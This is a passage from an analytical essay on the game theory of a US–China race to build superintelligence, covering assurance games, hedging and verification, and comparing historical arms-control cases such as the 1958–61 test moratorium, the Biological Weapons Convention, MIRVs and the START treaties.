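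The danger of losing control has the opposite effect, because losing control would harm everyone, whoever built the system. Suppose that danger makes racing alone worth −30 and mutual racing worth −40, while being left behind is still worth −50. The gain from mutual restraint is now 40 and the loss from misplaced trust is 10, so a state needs to be only 20 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint. States that fear superintelligence more than each other can therefore tolerate a lot of doubt about each other's restraint.

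Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. The United States sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. They expect the United States to go ahead. If it valued winning no more than the status quo, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent confident that China would too. Verification would have to be very good to give it that confidence.

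### Why an assurance game can still end in a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that any AI treaty would survive, because he thinks breakout would be too easy and too tempting. A philosophy teacher replied to him and others in a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The post gives a formula for how dangerous AI must be before a state would prefer to hold back alongside a restrained rival. Let *V* be the value of winning safely, *H* the harm from losing control, and *q* the probability that the winner loses control. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A state that races alone expects (1 − *q*)*V* − *qH*, which is worse than zero when

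*q* > *V* / (*V* + *H*).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is an assurance game once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. The writer Hunter Ash argued that a deal would be hopeless unless the risk were well above 50 per cent. By this formula, he is right only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

The post also points out that the harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula, so however bad it would be, it cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But greater harm does mean that a state needs more confidence that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 per cent, losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and both sides are equally likely to win if both race. A state then needs 44 per cent confidence if losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, and 71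 per cent if it is five times as bad. Aschenbrenner could therefore accept that the race is an assurance game and still expect a treaty to fail.

A hedge changes these calculations for both sides. Suppose Washington builds a compute reserve that would let it recover from a Chinese breakout. In the version of Katzke and Futerman's game where being left behind is worth −50, the reserve might raise that value to −10, and the confidence Washington needs would fall from 86 to 58 per cent. Washington would then be more likely to keep complying. But the reserve could also leave Beijing further behind if Washington broke out. If Beijing now values that outcome at −100, it needs 93 per cent confidence, and seeing the reserve has probably made it less confident than before.

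### Fear of the other side's fear

Each side's confidence also depends on what it thinks the other side believes. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), included in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into an attack that neither wanted. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect.

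In Schelling's formal model, neither side needs to be greedy to attack. Each has an imperfect warning system and may attack because of a false alarm, and each knows this about the other. Striking first is better than being struck first, so the chance that one side will attack by mistake makes a deliberate attack more attractive to the other.

An AI agreement would have warning systems too. If inspectors ran a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate every day at 100 compliant data centres, they could expect about one false alarm a day. They could check most of these, but each government would still wonder whether the other might act on one before inspectors finished checking it.

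In Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), players are unsure of each other's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) give a simple version of his game in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. As in Kydd's 1997 model, states are either greedy or security seekers. In the simple version, greedy states always race, and security seekers have assurance-game preferences. The states' types are independent, and both states choose once, at the same time. Each state knows the probability the other assigns to its being greedy.

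Acemoglu and Wolitzky set the payoff from mutual restraint at 1 and from mutual racing at 0. A state that races alone gets *g*, which is less than 1, and a state left behind gets −*l*. Security seekers can both hold back only if neither thinks the probability that the other is greedy is higher than

(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

The earlier threshold can also be expressed as the most mistrust a state can bear before it leaves the agreement. That limit is 89 per cent with Katzke and Futerman's figures, and 14 per cent if being left behind is valued at −50.

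The agreement holds only if each state's estimate of the chance that the other is greedy stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 14 per cent and everyone, including Beijing, is certain that Washington wants only security. But Washington sees a 20 per cent chance that Beijing is greedy, so it races. Beijing can predict this and races too, leaving the agreement purely because Washington is afraid.

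Even when both pass, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two security seekers will both race if each expects the other to, no matter how much they trust each other's aims.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that this trap can disappear if one state moves first and the other can see what it did. A first mover that trusts its partner enough will hold back, and a security seeker that sees this will hold back too. But this works only if the second state rarely mistakes restraint for racing. If the payoff for being left behind is −50, taking turns makes restraint easier only when the chance of such a mistake is below about 1.7 per cent. If the chance is above 15 per cent, and the second state would respond to apparent racing by racing, the first would not hold back even if it were certain its partner was a security seeker. Governments could easily misread compute reserves that often.

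It also matters whether a state knows that its rival has misread it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled states that play repeatedly but care only about the current round. If both states know about every mistake, two security seekers eventually learn to trust each other. If only the state that misread its rival knows what it thought it saw, the two can get stuck in permanent conflict.

Kydd concluded that spirals between two security seekers probably make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. But in the repeated game with private mistakes, these spirals can remain fairly likely even when mistakes are extremely rare. An AI agreement would probably be closer to the repeated game, because intelligence agencies seldom tell a rival what they think they have seen in its data centres.

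### How a few committed racers can make everyone arm

A very small chance that the rival is greedy does no harm in Kydd's two-type game, because it is below the threshold. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that this result can disappear if states differ by degree rather than falling into two types.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build weapons. If neither builds, both get zero. A government that builds alone gets a small bonus, and one that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses *d*. Building also has a cost *c*, which might include money, moral qualms or political trouble. In an AI race, it would also include fear of losing control. Each government knows only its own cost, which it draws independently from the same continuous range. No cost is as high as *d*, so every government would build if it were sure that its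 rival would.

A few governments have costs so low that they would build whatever the other side did. Suppose, with invented figures, that *d* is 10, the bonus is 0.1 and every cost between 0 and 5 is equally likely. Two per cent of possible governments then have costs below 0.1 and would always build. A slightly more reluctant government would hold back if it were sure of its rival, but a 2 per cent chance of losing 10 is enough to make it build. Counting governments like this one raises the share expected to build to 6 per cent, which frightens slightly more reluctant ones into building too. Repeating the calculation gives 14 per cent, then 29, then 60 and then everyone.

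Baliga and Sjöström proved that this contagion reaches every possible government if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c*

for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a government's cost is no higher than *c*. It can stop if low costs are rare. In the example, if the other 98 per cent of governments all had costs above 1, a 2 per cent chance of facing a committed builder would not be enough to make any of them arm. The contagion also requires uncertainty on both sides. If everyone knew that one government was reluctant to build, the other could usually hold back safely.

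Talk can repair much of the damage, even when it isn't binding and lying carries no direct penalty. Suppose each government announces that it is a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to build. The governments most reluctant to build say dove and mean it. The keenest builders also say dove, because they hope to arm against a rival that stays unarmed. Those in between, who care most about matching the other side, say hawk. If both say hawk, neither builds. If one says hawk and the other dove, both build. If both say dove, the reluctant governments hold back and accept a small risk that the other is lying.

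They can accept this risk because talk has separated the governments in between from the doves. Fear has to spread from the keenest builders through these slightly more reluctant governments, so removing them interrupts the spread. If committed builders are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström regard Hitler as an insincere dove because he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached successful arms control agreements with it.

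The result is encouraging for American and Chinese talks on AI, but it holds only if the temptation to race alone is small. If a government would race even against a rival it knew to be restrained, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and talk achieves nothing. Even when the temptation is small, each side may ignore what the other says. Talk would not fix Schelling's problem either, because it does not make a warning system more accurate. In later work, Baliga and Sjöström added an extremist to study how a third party can manipulate the two sides. An AI company that expected to profit from a race could have similar motives.

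### Two models of the AI race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how much states must fear losing control before a moratorium on superintelligence serves their own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost *C*.

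A state that wins by racing keeps control with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85 after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is certain to keep control if it wins. σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is high, a lead or extra speed makes little difference to who wins.

In the paper's most competitive case, σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, so the loser gets nothing. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each wins half the time. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^((1 − *s*)/σ) = *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, so the racer wins about 82 per cent of the time.

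If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone can expect

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6. Below that, a state would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

If both states race, each can expect 0.425 − 0.15*C*. A state that pauses while its rival races can expect 0.182 − 0.1226*C*, because it still wins 18 per cent of the time and suffers only if the rival wins and loses control. The two values are equal when *C* is about 8.9. If *C* is higher, a state would pause even if it were certain that its rival would race.

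Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state's best choice depends on what its rival does, so the states are in an assurance game. The confidence in the last column of the table comes from applying the loss and gain formula to these payoffs.

| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe win | Best choice for equal rivals | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | No amount is enough |
| 2 | Match the rival | 79% |
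| 3 | Match the rival | 48% |
| 5 | Match the rival | 20% |
| 10 | Pause | None |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, can occur when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it by cutting corners.

The boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. If *W* is 0.7, so that the loser still gets something, the assurance game runs from about 0.8 to 5.9. The model also favours restraint, because two states that pause still end up with a superintelligence that one of them controls safely, and each has an even chance of being the winner. Neither would have that chance under a treaty that stopped anyone from building one.

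Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to expect more harm from losing control of AI. They cite researchers' warnings, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. These sources are good evidence of concern but much weaker evidence about policy. One of their main American examples is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They accept that room for a moratorium is limited at present.

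Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler model for RAND. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will reach AGI first and receive a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

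A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) in expected rewards and pays *c*. If the reward is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it is an assurance game, and the confidence a country needs to hold back works out at

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) / *c*.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, so that the reward for accelerating alone is 2. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate. If *c* is 2.5, a country needs 80 per cent confidence to hold back, and if *c* is 4, it needs 50 per cent.

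In this model, a country never holds back alone, however great the harm from acceleration. Its rival's acceleration has already done all of that harm to both countries, so the country may as well try to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that pauses alone reduces the total risk of losing control from 15 to about 12 per cent. If the harm would be extreme, that reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning. A treaty's survival could therefore depend on whether a second reckless project would add to the danger.

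Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI, and earn ordinary returns from AI until then. Restraint is easier to sustain when it brings high returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a country that cheats then has more to lose. Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round. If that chance rose over time, the expected benefits of continued cooperation would shrink, and an agreement that depended on them would weaken as AGI approached.

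The model explains how two countries can stay trapped in a race. But because its countries have complete information and agree about every risk and reward, it can't show how a misread hedge might have started the race.

### Does uncertainty restrain states or frighten them?

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that uncertainty favours restraint. He says no state can be confident of winning, because nobody knows which methods will succeed, what rivals have stolen or how new weapons would perform in a real war. States should therefore prefer arrangements that keep them safe whoever is ahead. He sees more danger if it becomes clear who is winning, because the losing side might then take extreme measures, possibly including the use of nuclear weapons.

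Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models teams that can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking a little less care over safety would put it ahead, but it has less reason to expect this if it doesn't know where it stands.

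Roussel and colleagues found that uncertainty about the technology also helps. If σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a state that races against a pausing rival wins only 68 per cent of the time instead of 82, because luck matters more relative to speed. The assurance game then applies when losing control is between about 0.8 and 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that thinks it would be twice as bad now needs only 6 per cent confidence in its rival, down from 79 per cent.

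A government may be very uncertain about the technology but fairly sure about its rival, or the reverse. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied races of this kind in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Abraham and colleagues cite them among researchers who have examined how changing what competitors know could promote cooperation. Roussel and colleagues' σ covers only uncertainty about the technology. They conjecture that not knowing who is ahead would also make a moratorium more stable, but they have not modelled this.

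Doubt about a rival's motives seems less likely to help. It drives the contagion in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where governments arm because they don't know how reluctant the other side is to do so. A state may therefore be safer if its rival can't tell exactly how good its AI systems are but can tell that it doesn't want a race.

Even uncertainty about who is ahead restrains a government only if it weighs all the possibilities by their likelihood. One that plans for the worst assumes that its rival is ahead. Suppose two states are equal, but each plans as though its rival were far enough ahead to win 73 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. By Roussel and colleagues' formula, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, each would then pause alongside a pausing rival only if *C* were at least 2.8, instead of 1.6. Suppose both governments put *C* at 2. If they planned as equals, an agreement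 could survive with each side 79 per cent confident that the other would pause. If both planned as though they were behind, each would race even if it were certain that the other would pause.

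## What hedging did to past arms agreements

The figures in these models are mostly invented, but the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, hedged within actual arms agreements for decades. Five cases have enough evidence to compare. One agreement collapsed in less than three years. The others lasted much longer, but in two of them hedging caused much of the harm that arms control was supposed to prevent.

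### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without signing a treaty, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year if Moscow did too, and at the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume, though it held off (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The Soviet government had promised in August 1959 not to resume unless the Western powers did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*.

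Both sides prepared for the moratorium to fail, the Americans rather half-heartedly. William Ogle, a physicist who helped to run American tests, describes the American preparations in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). The United States disbanded its Pacific testing task force and largely dismantled the test site there, but in Nevada it kept its contractors working and dug tunnels that could contain underground explosions. Officials charged some of this work to Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting secret underground tests, which would help to enforce a ban. The programme thus gave cover to preparations for the moratorium's end.

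American officials disagreed about what would happen if Moscow noticed the test preparations. In the spring of 1961 General Austin Betts, who ran the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that news of them might suggest the United States was negotiating in bad faith, so he kept them quiet and small. The physicist Norman Ramsey, one of the commission's advisers, thought they could become public without harming the talks. In July reporters toured the Nevada site and wrote that work was under way on two tunnel complexes for nuclear tests.

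By then the Soviet Union was much further ahead in its own preparations. On 10 July Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that he had decided to resume testing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. At the end of July Khrushchev told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test but he had so far put off the decision.

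On 28 August the American ambassador in Geneva presented a new offer, and the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay away from part of Siberia. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Washington learned through intelligence channels that the Soviet Union had decided to resume nuclear testing only shortly before Moscow announced it on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. The first explosion came on 1 September, and 44 more followed in the next two months. Time's *The Atom* reported that most American experts thought such a series must have taken at least a year to prepare.

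The Soviet announcement claimed that the United States was about to start underground tests and was only waiting for a pretext. It also complained that France, an American ally, had been testing since 1960. The tunnels may have made the first claim easier to believe, but they probably didn't cause the Soviet decision. If the American experts were right about the year of preparation, the Soviets had begun preparing before Kennedy took office and long before the reporters' visit.

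Other motives seem to have mattered more. The CIA (1961) judged that the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role. A week after the first test, a Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the lead the United States had gained from earlier testing. He put the totals at more than a hundred American tests and 70 Soviet ones, though the American figure was closer to 200.

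Kennedy decided to respond after the third Soviet test. He wanted an explosion larger than the first Soviet one, but the best his scientists could manage on 15 September was an underground test of 2.6 kilotons, less than a fifth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the moratorium ended. Kennedy had meanwhile concluded that, although the Russians were to blame for fooling the Americans once, the Americans would be to blame if it happened again.

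For three years the two sides had argued about how to detect secret explosions. A panel of scientists told Kennedy that summer that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret but that nobody had evidence that it had. The Soviet Union had concealed its preparations for testing, which no pledge forbade and which the seismic stations under discussion in Geneva could not have detected. Inspectors who could tell only whether a data centre was training a forbidden model would likewise miss preparations to train one.

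### Readiness to resume after 1963

The three governments signed a narrower treaty in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The American military agreed to support it on conditions strongly influenced by the surprise of 1961.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists four safeguards. The United States would run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories so that good scientists would stay, improve its ability to detect violations, and keep the facilities needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The last safeguard was a hedge in the strict sense. Until Congress ended it in 1993, the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready in Nevada and Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. Burr and Montford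 put the total cost at between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

The Soviet Union could easily have known about the readiness programme. Kennedy publicly assured the Senate about readiness in order to win its consent to the treaty, and an island test base is hard to hide. Soviet leaders' view of the programme is unclear, but they did not leave the treaty, and neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again.

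One reason may be that there was so little to gain from breaking the treaty. The Joint Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to test secretly whenever it could do so in reasonable safety, but they judged that such tests would be a relatively minor factor in the military balance if the safeguards were in place. In the terms used earlier, they assumed the worst about Soviet intentions but had a long tolerable lag. They were more worried that the treaty would make Western countries complacent.

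*Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (Office of the Historian, 1963), written for Robert McNamara a few weeks earlier, expressed less confidence that violations would be caught. It warned that the evidence would nearly always be ambiguous, so the government would struggle to justify leaving the treaty. It cited Washington's recent trouble deciding how to react to signs of Soviet atmospheric tests that June. A hedge let a government that could not prove cheating wait for better evidence without falling far behind.

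The treaty also allowed both sides to keep testing underground. These tests became routine, so weapons scientists kept their skills and their jobs, and the arms race went on with less fallout. The readiness programme may have been harmless mainly because the treaty restrained so little. The programme also weakened with time. By 1985, according to the foreword to Ogle's book, underground work sustained only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require.

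### Biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had officially ended its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, writes in *Biohazard* that it stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

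If Soviet officials believed that the United States was also cheating, their programme was a hedge, like the secret research team imagined earlier but on an enormous scale. There is some evidence that they did. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, found that Soviet officials appeared to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were making one. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the two historians suggest that American intelligence had spread false stories about a secret American programme and that communist leaders came to believe them.

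That belief probably explains some of what the Soviet Union built, but not why it had a programme at all. The programme began in the 1920s and had decades of institutional momentum before anyone could suspect the United States of violating the convention. The weapons were also poorly suited to deterring an American attack. Leitenberg testified in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the United States outside Alaska. He concluded that the targets would have been in Europe, on its periphery and in China. He found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles. The programme was also secret, so it could not have deterred anyone.

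Because the Soviet biological weapons programme was secret, it did not provoke other countries into responding for most of its existence. An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused American suspicions, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. The following March, the United States and Britain protested privately and asked Moscow to shut the programme down. The History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes Soviet documents showing that officials decided to continue the cover-up even then.

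After discovering one of the largest violations in the history of arms control, the United States stayed in the convention and did not start making biological weapons again. It had given them up before the convention existed and could threaten nuclear retaliation against any biological attack. The Cold War was also ending, and Western leaders did not want to endanger Mikhail Gorbachev. The convention is still in force, and Russia says it complies. Western officials have continued to doubt this, partly because, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes, equipment and skills from the pharmaceutical industry could also serve a weapons programme.

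This case shows that a treaty can stay in force while one side builds the weapons it bans. If the Soviet Union was hedging out of fear, the convention also failed in a way that neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model quite describes. The Soviet Union would have been arming against an American programme that no longer existed, and the United States could not have corrected the mistake because it did not know about it. Inspections might have helped the Soviet Union as well as the United States, by showing Soviet officials that the American programme had really ended.

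### Multiple warheads and the 1972 missile defence treaty

In the 1960s American engineers found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. One of the main justifications for these multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) was insurance against the missile defence that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Many warheads would overwhelm a defence that might stop a few. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, later described MIRVs as a "needed hedge" against the Soviet system, in an essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes.

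The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 removed most of the danger that the hedge was meant to guard against. It limited each side to two small defensive sites, and later to one. During the negotiations, some American officials had argued that strict limits on defences would relieve both sides of the pressure to add offensive weapons, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). Others had wanted to ban MIRVs.

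Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, kept missiles with multiple warheads. An agreement signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that month, presents the agreement as a success: "we are stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own."

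Laird's essay helps explain why the hedge outlived its original purpose. He also valued MIRVs because they were a cheap way to modernise, more warheads would survive a Soviet first strike, and many members of Congress opposed a larger missile force. By 1972 MIRVs had several supporters and uses, and the treaty had dealt with only one of those uses.

The Soviet Union could see the American MIRV programme clearly, because the United States tested the missiles in flight and talked about them openly, but it could not tell how many warheads any particular missile carried. From the mid-1970s it deployed its own MIRVs, on much larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

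MIRVs also gave an advantage to whichever side struck first. Suppose an attacker uses two warheads against each enemy missile silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, so attacking makes its position worse. But a missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos. MIRVs meant to preserve one side's ability to retaliate could therefore also be used to destroy the other side's, and an observer had no way to tell which use their owner intended.

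According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, Soviet MIRVs were "emerging as a real threat" to American land-based missiles by the late 1970s. The United States began a large build-up of its own. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Pavel Podvig attributes this build-up largely to the Soviet programme, although he thinks the danger was exaggerated.

It is not certain that the United States could have avoided the threat from Soviet MIRVs by giving up its own. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the American hedge Nixon and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake", but this criticism assumes that a ban was available and that the Soviet Union would otherwise have held back. In 1970 each side proposed a ban that the other was sure to refuse. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet proposal allowed continued testing. Soviet missile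 designers also had their own reasons to want the technology. Still, the decision to keep MIRVs after the treaty made it almost impossible to find out whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a serious offer.

The ABM Treaty lasted for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Hedging with MIRVs may have helped the treaty to last by making a nationwide defence look futile, but it also seems to have undermined the effort to limit offensive weapons.

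### Stored warheads after 1994

The last case began after the Cold War. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, took effect in December 1994. START II, signed in 1993, would have limited each side to 3,000 to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Neither treaty required either country to destroy the warheads it removed.

In September 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States wanted to "hedge against a reversal of reform in Russia" (Federation of American Scientists, 1994). It would keep many of the removed warheads in storage. Advisers to the US nuclear command had argued for enough weapons to match Russia's and for the ability to react as quickly as Russian politics might change, according to Nukestrat's *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994*. The United States was hedging against what a future Russian government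 might do rather than responding to the current one's actions.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that the hedge could reach 3,200 warheads: up to 700 that could go back onto Minuteman missiles, 1,000 for submarine missiles and 1,500 for bombers. The active force was about 3,400, so the United States could have almost doubled its deployed force without making any new warheads.

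START II made this easier because both countries could comply by taking warheads off existing missiles instead of scrapping the missiles. NTI's *START II* explains that each side could remove up to four warheads per missile from two types of missile, and up to five from each of another 105 missiles. The second allowance suited Russia, which wanted to keep some of its six-warhead SS-19s. But Russia would have had to destroy its largest multiple-warhead missiles, whereas the United States could keep most of its missiles and put the warheads back later.

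Russian critics of START II objected to this imbalance, and Russian negotiators raised it. At Helsinki in 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a third treaty should cover the destruction of warheads and help prevent a rapid increase in their number, but they never concluded it. In 2002 Russia again asked for reductions that neither side could easily reverse, but it signed a treaty that let both countries keep warheads in storage.

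START I ran for its full fifteen years, but START II never took effect. The Russian parliament delayed ratification until 2000, and in June 2002 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by the treaty, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The dispute over missile defence finally ended START II, but Russia had also objected to the warheads kept in storage as a hedge, the enlargement of NATO and the cost of building new single-warhead missiles. The hedge therefore made an agreement harder to ratify, but there is little sign that it led Russia to leave one already in force.

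### Comparing the cases

| Agreement and hedge | Could the rival see it? | How soon could its owner use it? | How the rival reacted | What happened to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium: Soviet test preparations | Not until the last few days | A day after the announcement | Saw bad faith and resumed testing within about two weeks | Collapsed |
| Test moratorium: American tunnels in Nevada | Partly, through the press | Two weeks for a small underground test | Cited American readiness when it resumed testing | Collapsed |
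| 1963 test ban: readiness for atmospheric tests | Yes | Probably months | No known response | Survived |
| Biological Weapons Convention: secret Soviet programme | Hardly at all until 1989 | Quickly, from existing stocks and production lines | Protested privately | Survived without restraining the Soviet Union |
| ABM Treaty: American MIRVs | Yes, but not the number on each missile | At once | Deployed its own MIRVs | Lasted until 2002, while offensive forces grew |
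| START treaties: stored American warheads | Yes, in outline | Days for bombers, much longer for missiles | Objected and asked for warheads to be destroyed | START I ran its full term; START II never took effect |

Three agreements with visible hedges lasted a long time, and the agreement that collapsed involved a hidden hedge. But the Biological Weapons Convention survived an enormous hidden programme. The visible hedges were also the legal ones. Negotiators had discussed them or deliberately left them out of the text, so each side knew roughly what it was accepting when it signed. These cases therefore cannot show whether openness made the hedges tolerable or whether governments were open about them because they were already tolerable.

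*Speed.* A hedge that could be used quickly did not always destroy an agreement. MIRVs were ready from the day they were deployed, yet the ABM Treaty lasted for decades. Speed better explains which hedges provoked a military response. The Soviet Union matched American MIRVs, and the United States responded to the sudden Soviet tests, but neither the slow American preparations for atmospheric tests nor the warheads in storage drew a similar response. This pattern fits the earlier breakout calculation. The exception is the Soviet biological programme, but in that case the United States did not know what it was facing.

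*Security from nuclear weapons.* In every case both sides already had nuclear weapons, so neither expected a violation to leave it at the other's mercy. The Joint Chiefs could accept a treaty that they expected the Soviet Union to cheat on, and the first Bush administration could respond to the discovery of a vast biological weapons programme with a diplomatic note. The moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union felt less secure than it did later. The missile gap had turned out to favour the United States, and American weapons designers had far more test results. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness.

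This third explanation is the most persuasive but also the hardest to test, because there is no case in which the two sides lacked nuclear weapons. The moratorium also differed from the other agreements in other ways. It was only a set of parallel promises, had no rules for leaving, and ended during a crisis over Berlin that might have destroyed it whatever either side had prepared.

These five cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not independent of each other. All involve the same two countries, several involve the same officials, and the lessons of 1961 shaped the safeguards of 1963. They were also chosen because they are well documented, but the records are mostly American, so Soviet motives are much less certain than American ones. None involves AI or any other technology that improves as quickly. Unlike a reserve of chips, a warhead stored in 1994 was no more powerful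 ten years later.

The crucial difference for an AI agreement may be its higher stakes. The record since 1963 is fairly reassuring about slow, declared hedges, but none of these agreements had to survive the fear that a small lead could let one side disarm the other.

### The ban that nobody signed

Fear of cheating prevented some agreements altogether, and a list of agreements that contained hedges leaves these out. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent almost five years trying to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and they failed mainly because they couldn't agree on inspections.

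In 1958 experts from both sides agreed that a network of 170 stations could identify 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A few months later the US Air Force reported from new data that many more Soviet earthquakes would look like small nuclear tests. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that unless the United States inspected about 1,715 tremors a year, it had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. A physicist at the RAND Corporation had also worked out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a cavern, which for a ten-kiloton test would need to be about a million cubic metres. One panel thought the idea impractical but could find no flaw in the theory.

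Eisenhower concluded that underground tests seemed impossible to control. The United States asked for about 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered three. The United States later lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists had challenged its figures, and some of its own scientists had doubts, but the analysis was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. By the time better research from Project Vela corrected it in 1962, both sides were committed to their positions. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests because banning them would have required inspectors.

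## Reserves and sabotage threats as deterrents to breaking out

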